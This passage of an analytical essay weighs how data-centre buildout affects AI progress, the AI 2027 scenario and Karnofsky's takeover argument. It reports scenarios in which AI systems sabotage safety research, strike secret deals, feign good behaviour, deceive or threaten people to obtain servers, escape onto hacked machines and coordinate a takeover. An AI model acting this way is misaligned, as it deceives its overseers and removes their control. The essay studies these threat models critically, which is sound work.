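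The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI systems reach that standard later, so more of the progress towards it happens during the slowdown. If the slowdown stretches the doubling time from seven months to 14, a milestone that is three doublings away will arrive 21 months late, and one that is six doublings away 42 months late. The results are also sensitive to γ. If γ falls as compute grows, as the tailing-off in the two model families weakly suggests, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

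Recent measurements make the four-year delay for one-month tasks look too long. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. On the old trend of one doubling every seven months, the leading model in March 2026 would have had a horizon of about seven hours. That month METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, although METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take two years on the old trend, or just over one year at the four months per doubling that Anthropic gives in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Either way, AI systems would reach one-month tasks by about the time OpenAI's slowdown was due to begin, so the slowdown would delay them very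 little. It could still delay longer or more demanding tasks by years.

The faster progress seems to extend beyond METR's tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that progress at the frontier had nearly doubled in speed since about April 2024. This is only modest support, because the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR researcher judged that forecasts of AI's software engineering ability made in January 2026 were much too conservative just a few weeks later.

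A more basic limitation is that the forecast assumes that the amount of compute for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve, and that research labour does not. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve the algorithms quickly without many more chips. Their results therefore aren't evidence against such an acceleration. In an appendix they add human researchers to the equations, and halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. AI systems doing research could multiply much faster than that, and slower compute growth would then cause less delay.

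### Compute or better methods

It is hard to tell how much of AI's progress is due to compute because, as companies spent more, they bought more chips, hired more researchers and found better methods at the same time. Ho and colleagues tried to separate these factors by first measuring the effect of compute on capability within families of models that share a training method. They then attributed the remaining progress to algorithms. Their central estimate is that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, of which about 0.3 would have happened with no increase in training compute. Mertens and colleagues found a much smaller role for algorithms.

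But Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and these gave very different results. The method attributes most of the historical progress to algorithms if compute has a weak effect within a family, and much less if the effect is strong. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of how fast algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability range from threefold to 60-fold a year. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

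| Source | What it uses | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022 to 2025 | A little over 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5-fold (range 2 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | A scale built from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | The models that reached each level with the least compute, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

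MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures how quickly efficient models catch up with abilities that other models already have, which developers can speed up by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. This rate matters for enforcing a limit on training runs. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, it takes about four years to fall 100-fold, but at 60-fold a year it takes just over one. The rate is a weaker guide to how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

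Prices are an even worse guide. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but this partly reflects competition between companies and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes the same research as estimating the algorithmic part at around threefold. Other price comparisons cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) show falls of nine- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

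Compute and algorithms may also be impossible to separate completely, because some methods are much more useful at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested many of the individual improvements on small models, the combined gain was less than tenfold. Most of the progress they could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In their experiments, transformers were about eight times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

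If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a halt in compute growth would also stop some of what people count as algorithmic progress. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they had to extrapolate a long way to modern systems. They get some support from a review in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stagnates when compute stops growing. But they also point out that researchers with fixed compute might put more effort into methods that work well at small scale, as academic laboratories already do.

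The scale-dependence also matters for the order in which a government might try to restrict AI. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats it as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research won't work without limits on compute, since existing ideas could become more valuable just because companies have more chips.

OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. Yet GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale by about as much as the frontier normally advances in a year.

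OpenAI achieved this by giving a smaller model more post-training, the stage in which a model already trained on a large body of text practises solving problems and following instructions. The company still needed a lot of compute to find out what worked. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 therefore shows that the size of a single training run is a poor measure of progress, but it's weak evidence that OpenAI could have made the same progress with fewer data centres.

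### The objection that scaling is not enough

Many critics doubt that any amount of compute would turn today's methods into general intelligence. *Are AI existential risks real*, a July 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that scaling up training had "hit a wall" and that language models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also cited a 2023 paper by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued that a system trained only on language would never approach human intelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport claims in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is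 many key innovations away.

Later benchmark results have weakened the claim about a wall. Ho and colleagues ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the hardest benchmarks they studied. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, which makes it harder to pass by recalling facts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% when it released it in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra six months later. The model scored 99.9% when it used software that OpenAI had designed to help it manage its information.

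One reader commenting on Newport's post made a similar point about ARC-AGI-3, and another replied that benchmarks are self-contained checks of knowledge and don't measure raw intelligence. The reply is right that a puzzle or a mathematics problem is much tidier than most work, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. But the results are evidence against the idea that progress had stalled. Newport doesn't name any ability that more scaling would fail to produce, so it is hard to say what result would count against his claim.

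The survey and the argument from language are harder to test because companies have since changed their methods. LeCun still believed in September 2026 that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, agree that scaling up the original method, in which a model learns to predict text, won't be enough on its own. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the success of AI. They note that training on problems and simulated tasks now often uses at least as much compute as learning from text. An argument about systems that learn only from text therefore no longer applies directly to the leading models.

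Critics may be right that superintelligence requires new ideas. This possibility weakens the claim that chips alone will produce it, and makes any predicted date much less certain. Data centres would still matter, because researchers need compute to find and test new ideas. The buildout would have little effect on the arrival of superintelligence only if large experiments didn't help researchers find the missing ideas.

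### Whether more of the same becomes something new

Even if compute keeps improving AI, the improvement might never amount to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues reserve that term for AI that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem. They ask whether enough extra quantity can produce a change in kind, but don't claim to know.

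Some researchers point to "emergent" abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Genewein and colleagues warn that some of these jumps may come from how people score the tests. In the ten-step task, for example, a steady rise in accuracy per step looks like a sudden leap if researchers count only complete solutions. The leap is real for anyone who needs the whole task done, but it doesn't show that the system has acquired a new kind of thinking.

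In their stronger argument, Genewein and colleagues suppose that developers build an AI about as capable as an ordinary person, then run millions or billions of copies at many times human speed. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step up to superintelligence, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. On this view, once someone has built a human-level system, compute could produce superintelligence without any further improvement in the model.

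The copies might not achieve so much. Human organisations benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether near-identical copies would gain as much from working together. They also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that systems trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. They think it very unlikely that a present-day model trained only on science from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but no single person from that time could have done so either, because it took many people centuries of observation and experiment. The fairer comparison is with a large group of AI systems that can run their own experiments, though extra chips often couldn't speed those experiments up.

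Genewein and colleagues conclude that the main uncertainty may be whether scaling can continue for long enough. They estimate that each year computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these trends increase "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, about tenfold a year. They argue that if investment stopped growing, the other two trends would still cut the cost of running today's AI by at least a factor of four a year.

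The equations of Whitfill and colleagues imply a less dramatic effect from flat spending. Research compute would still grow 1.5-fold a year as chips improved, but algorithms would also improve only about 1.5-fold a year because experiments would expand more slowly. The time horizon would then double roughly every two years instead of every seven months. AI progress would therefore continue but much more slowly, unless AI systems could do enough of the research themselves to make up for the missing chips.

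## AI 2027 and whether AI research needs ever more compute

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. It runs month by month from the construction of giant data centres to the death of every human in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. The group presents the scenario as one of many possible futures, and made it detailed so that people could later check it against events.

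How plausible the AI 2027 scenario is depends a good deal on how many chips AI research needs. If AI systems doing research could make rapid progress with the chips they already had, a slower buildout would make little difference once those systems existed. Otherwise, the number of data centres would largely determine how fast the research advanced.

### The scenario

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds the biggest data centres in the world. Its public model in late 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4, and its new data centres could train one with 10^28. OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up its own research, so each generation helps build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speed-up with a multiplier that compares how fast algorithms improve with and without AI's help.

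| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code under close supervision | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some human guidance | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human at AI research | 50 |

The multiplier in AI 2027 covers only algorithms. In the scenario, algorithms improve ten times as fast in June 2027 as they would without AI, but OpenBrain's compute still grows at its normal speed. Algorithms and compute had each contributed about half of past progress, so AI as a whole advances only about five times as fast, reaching superintelligence in December.

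In AI 2027, a shortage of compute slows AI research at every stage. In March OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. In September it runs 300,000 copies of a better-than-human researcher at about 50 times human speed, but it lacks the chips to test all their ideas. The leading Chinese company progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

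By then OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, has aims that nobody intended, because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using it, with the Chinese company only two months behind. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. Politicians and generals come to rely on the successor, which makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. The single AI that replaces them both covers much of the world with robot factories and, in mid-2030, kills the people in its way.

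### The scenario's dates and the real buildout

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the chip supply for the AI 2027 scenario. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. More efficient chips would contribute a factor of about 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. The leading company's compute would grow faster, at 3.4-fold a year, because its share of the total would also rise.

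These assumptions have held up well. OpenBrain needs six gigawatts of power in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five to six gigawatts by the end of that year. Epoch AI expects this to roughly quadruple their computing capacity. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than OpenBrain's $40 billion. But individual training runs have been smaller than the scenario assumed. Training a leading model takes about a tenth of the operations that OpenBrain used in late 2025.

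The authors have moved some of their dates later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, August 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. When they published it, they still thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a note saying that changes to their model had made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. They also thought that the events of 2027, in which AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything, could plausibly happen five times more slowly or five times faster.

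A delay of a few years would make the date in AI 2027's title wrong but would not weaken its argument much. The argument depends more on whether AI labour could speed up research fiftyfold when chips for experiments are scarce.

### A model of compute and research labour

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, write code and interpret results. It also needs chips to run the experiments. A company can multiply its AI researchers quickly by running more copies or making each copy cheaper to run, but that doesn't give it more chips for experiments. Economists often describe this sort of problem with the equation

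Y = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

where Y is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute contributes. The number p, which is at most 1, reflects how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and a lower p makes it harder.

Suppose that a = 0.5 and that compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, so research output (Y) is also 1. If p is negative and AI labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, L^p shrinks towards zero and research output approaches 0.5^(1/p). With p = −1, the limit is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so research can at most double in speed. With p = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32, or 32 times the original speed.

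Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p). If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by about σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

| p | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
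| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

In this example, the scenario's fiftyfold speed-up is possible only if p is above about −0.18. The ceiling also depends on a, which at the starting point equals compute's share of research spending if companies spend efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for all the rest, a is about 0.67, and the two ceilings fall from 2 and 32 to 1.5 and 7.6.

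Each ceiling is proportional to compute. With a = 0.5 and p = −1, halving the number of chips cancels the entire gain from unlimited AI labour. With p = −0.2, the same cut would still leave research 16 times as fast as at the start. The buildout is therefore decisive if labour is a poor substitute for compute, but matters much less if software can improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. The equation implies that with half as many chips for running its AI and for experiments, the same progress would take two weeks. Fewer data centres might have delayed the arrival of Agent-4 by years, but once OpenBrain had it, they would delay further progress very little.

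### Estimates of substitution

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A larger shift towards compute would suggest that it can take over more of the work of research staff.

Their first estimate treats all research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, there is no ceiling on what extra AI labour can add. Their second estimate, −0.10, accounts for the growing size of the leading models. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, each experiment uses more compute as models grow, so experiments can become more expensive even while chips become cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero,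 extra labour adds nothing unless a company also runs more experiments.

The two estimates have opposite implications for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI research keeps speeding up without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, such an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it requires each advance to make the next proportional advance easier. Under that condition, a fixed staff of human researchers could also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

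Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. Assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of full-scale experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

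The idea behind the second estimate still seems more realistic, since some of the most important past improvements worked much better at large scale. If the first estimate were right, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. This is a reason to doubt the 2.58 figure, though it doesn't show that the true value is near zero.

People who expect a software-only explosion can reply that good researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose better ideas and learn from small tests what would happen at full scale. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives the same answer, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. AI systems' advantage over people in learning from small experiments would have to keep growing, and nobody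 has measured whether it would.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more optimistic about substitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research and development in general and assumes that a 1% increase in cognitive labour raises research effort by 0.7%. A thousand times as much labour would then multiply research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of US research spending. If labour's share is nearer a third in AI research, the same increase in labour gives only a tenfold gain. The equation also sets σ at 1, which rules out a ceiling by assumption, so it can't show whether one exists.

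Human labour could also be a bottleneck. The equation above assumes that an AI researcher can fully replace a human one, whereas *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Cheaper AI lets a company run more copies on the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI leaves fewer tasks for people. A company could therefore run millions of AI coders and still have to wait for a few people with good judgement about which experiments to run.

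Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could learn more about how much AI research depends on compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A simpler option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling the staff alone would help very little, that would be evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

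### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does a good deal of their research work. All of the following are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collect them from company publications:

- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, in a survey for the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
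- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.
- The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI coding systems grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and OpenAI's figure describes how the company uses its compute, not what it gains from it. A share that has grown 100-fold must also have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of between 1.4- and twofold, which are also self-assessments. According to the technical reports on new models, AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but it often fails at complex debugging.

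Cunningham and colleagues derive their 15% threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration from the condition

r × g × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, and g is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. So g has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

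The present figure of 9% per point is based on the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. A twofold gain, the top of METR's range, would give only about 4% per point.

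The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks. The 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit per point was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%. Their list of evidence also includes an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%. But research inputs have probably grown faster since companies began running so many coding agents, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The fourfold figure is generous, so their conclusion that the feedback can't yet sustain itself is probably right, but the calculation doesn't rule out that it soon will.

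Before most of this evidence appeared, forecasters considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave 8%.

### Objections to rapid growth

Crossing the threshold would not be enough for an intelligence explosion if progress soon became harder. Research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more effort to sustain the same rate of improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress would slow without growing research effort. AI labour could offset the increasing difficulty, but only if it grew fast enough.

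Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code could only double its speed. Others are held back by whichever step improves least. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. The total compute needed falls by about half, then stops falling until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some kinds of research much more than others, so progress may come in spurts. AI could also become excellent at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but remain less useful for finding the ideas that would lead to superintelligence.

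Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that progress would eventually level off. In one of their examples, AI speeds up algorithmic research 100-fold, and the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves five to ten times within weeks or months, then levels off. Training would still become 32 to 1,000 times cheaper. Their argument depends only on growth lasting until AI advances from superhuman coding to superintelligence, so the dispute is partly about how much progress is possible before it levels off.

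AI 2027 suggests that there is still a lot of room to make AI learn more efficiently. It estimates that even Agent-4 would need about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn equally well. The brain shows that much greater efficiency is physically possible, but not that AI systems could find a way to achieve it on computer chips within a few months.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion because nobody has observed one in the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed it. He argues that people, not AI models, invented every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He adds that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He argues that each improvement should be getting cheaper if AI were taking over its own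 development.

His evidence is weaker than it appears. No exam score can exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. He presents a smooth curve of falling prediction error as the observed record, but he calculated it from the growth of compute and a scaling law published in 2020, so it could not have shown an acceleration in algorithms even if there had been one. He quotes "McKenzie et al. (2025)" to support the claim that people still control every stage of development, but his reference list has no such work, so readers can't check the quotation. He also describes *AI 2027* as claiming that catastrophe is almost certain, but it has an ending in which people keep control.

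El Louadi is right that no self-sustaining acceleration had occurred by November 2025, and he admits that this doesn't rule one out later. The absence of an explosion in earlier decades is weak evidence against a future one, because the theory predicts an explosion only after AI can do most of the research. Rising spending fits the view that progress needs ever more compute. Such a need may be a reason to doubt a software-only explosion, but it would also make the buildout more important to AI progress.

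### When more data centres would matter most

The calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed, but better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which companies spend on more chips to produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software feedback alone were too weak. In their extended model, acceleration requires the contributions of all the loops to add up to more than 1. On the generous 9% figure, software contributes 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so the loops that work through money would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody has good estimates of how strong these loops are. They are also slower, because companies need time to build data centres and fill them with chips.

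If software feedback stays below the threshold, halting construction could prevent an acceleration that would otherwise happen. If it crosses the threshold without more compute, a halt would mainly work by delaying the first AI systems able to do the research. After that, the existing chips might well be enough to sustain the acceleration. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses only 6% of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 AI researchers, and another 25% for their experiments.

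## Could AI systems in data centres defeat humanity, and would everyone die?

Data centres could run enormous numbers of AI systems even if AI research never speeds up enough to produce a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that systems no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity if enough of them worked together. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, covers only whether they could win, not why they would turn against us, which depends on the argument about misalignment.

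Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. His argument is therefore about takeover, and a further argument is needed to show that takeover would lead to extinction.

### How many copies the chips could run

A company that has just trained a human-level system has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. Karnofsky takes his figures from "biological anchors", a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much compute such a system would need. He assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second for running one copy. The compute that went into training could then run a single copy for

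10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

A year lasts about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years. The company could run 300 million copies at once for one year.

Each copy could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Three hundred million copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year. Karnofsky regards this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

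Both inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the result changes in proportion:

| Operations to train the system | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 300 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 30 million |
| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3 million |
| 10^26 | 10^14 | 30,000 |

A training run of 10^30 operations would be 10,000 times as large as a recent leading one. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, companies would reach that size in just under six years. Karnofsky notes that 10^30 is about ten times what Cotra's report expects to be available in 2036, and that 10^14 is about a tenth of its central estimate for running a copy. Both choices raise the number of copies. But he also says that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give an even higher number, presumably because they imply that human-level AI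 would require much more compute to train.

Oddly, this calculation makes the danger look smaller as training methods improve. If a company could train a human-level system with 10^26 operations, about the size of a leading run today, the calculation would give only 30,000 copies. In practice the company could run copies on every chip it had, so it makes more sense to count chips than training operations.

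At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents could therefore run about 150 million copies at once if they did nothing else. The 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean forecast for the end of 2027 could run a billion. If each copy instead needs about 10^15 operations a second, Cotra's central estimate, the two figures fall to 15 million and 100 million. Either way, the chips for a very large AI population already exist or soon will, but no AI system is yet as capable as a person.

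The compute needed to run each copy is the harder input to check. Each copy would have enough for about one response from a present-day model every second. That is generous if a human-level system is about the size of today's models, since no person writes that fast. It may be too little if the system has to be much larger or has to reason at length before each decision.

Doubling the number of data centres doubles the number of AI copies that can run, but how much this adds to the risk depends on how many copies a takeover would need. If a million would be enough, today's chips can already run more than that, and new data centres would add little risk at this step. If it would take ten billion, the world would need about 67 times its present stock of chips, and a takeover would depend on the buildout. Nobody knows which number is closer. A slower buildout may also only delay the problem.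 If the stock of chips triples every year, as it did in 2025, a world with half as many chips would reach any given number less than eight months later.

### Whether the copies could win

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch the servers off would make a takeover harder, but he expects companies to have spread AI throughout the economy by then, perhaps including robots and weapons. The copies could behave well while they waited for an opportunity. Meanwhile they could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or could use a company's servers for their own plans while appearing to do its work. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of copies.

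The power requirements count against that last claim. At ten copies per chip, 300 million copies would need 30 million H100s. At roughly 1,000 watts each, these would draw 30 gigawatts, about 13 times the planned capacity of Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. Newer chips would need less power, but nobody could hide data centres of anything like that size underground. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether inspectors could find a secret site with 1,000 chips, but such a site would run only 10,000 copies. Most of a huge population would have to stay in data centres that people already know about, so a takeover would depend mainly on the owners not noticing what their chips were doing.

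AI copies that nobody switches off would still need people. Chips fail, power stations need fuel and maintenance, and chip factories employ large numbers of skilled workers. Karnofsky suggests that AI could recruit human allies or have robots built. Money would probably be enough to keep many workers at their jobs, especially if they didn't know they were working for an AI. Their help makes a takeover more plausible, but it also gives the AI a strong reason to keep them alive until machines can replace them.

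To defeat humanity, hundreds of millions of copies would also have to agree on a plan, keep it secret and act at the right moment. Karnofsky's calculation assumes that the systems coordinate against humanity, so it isn't evidence that they would. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than people do, because they had the same training and would tend to respond to a situation in the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did work together. But copies working on different tasks could have conflicting aims, and if copies do respond alike, developers can learn a good deal about all of them by testing a few.

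Rival companies and governments would have AI systems too, which might prevent any one group from taking over. Karnofsky replies that this "balance of power" wouldn't help if the AI systems had more in common with one another than with us. Whether they would depends on misalignment, not on the number of copies. If some systems remained on the side of people, new data centres would run more copies of those as well. More chips therefore shift the balance against humanity only if the extra copies are mostly hostile, or if hostile copies can take over chips that run friendly ones.

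Karnofsky also considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available chips. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could copy itself onto hacked or rented servers, earn money, and rent more. This is his most direct argument that data centres are part of the danger, because it applies even if their owners use them only for harmless work. However, an AI stealing computing power would have to avoid notice, and owners who pay for scarce chips have good reason to check what the chips are doing.

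He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. The comparison is a fair reason to think warnings might not be enough, but it doesn't show that people would ignore them, and many governments have put down revolts that they saw coming.

Karnofsky makes a good case that a takeover wouldn't require superintelligence. His argument still depends on AI systems that match people at remote work, share an aim that conflicts with ours, and escape control for long enough to act. More chips would help escaped copies stay out of control by giving them somewhere to run, but wouldn't make them hostile.

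### Why killing everyone is harder than taking over

RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, examined extinction separately in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). The report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

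The standard is much harder to meet than it sounds, because even extreme death rates leave many survivors:

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
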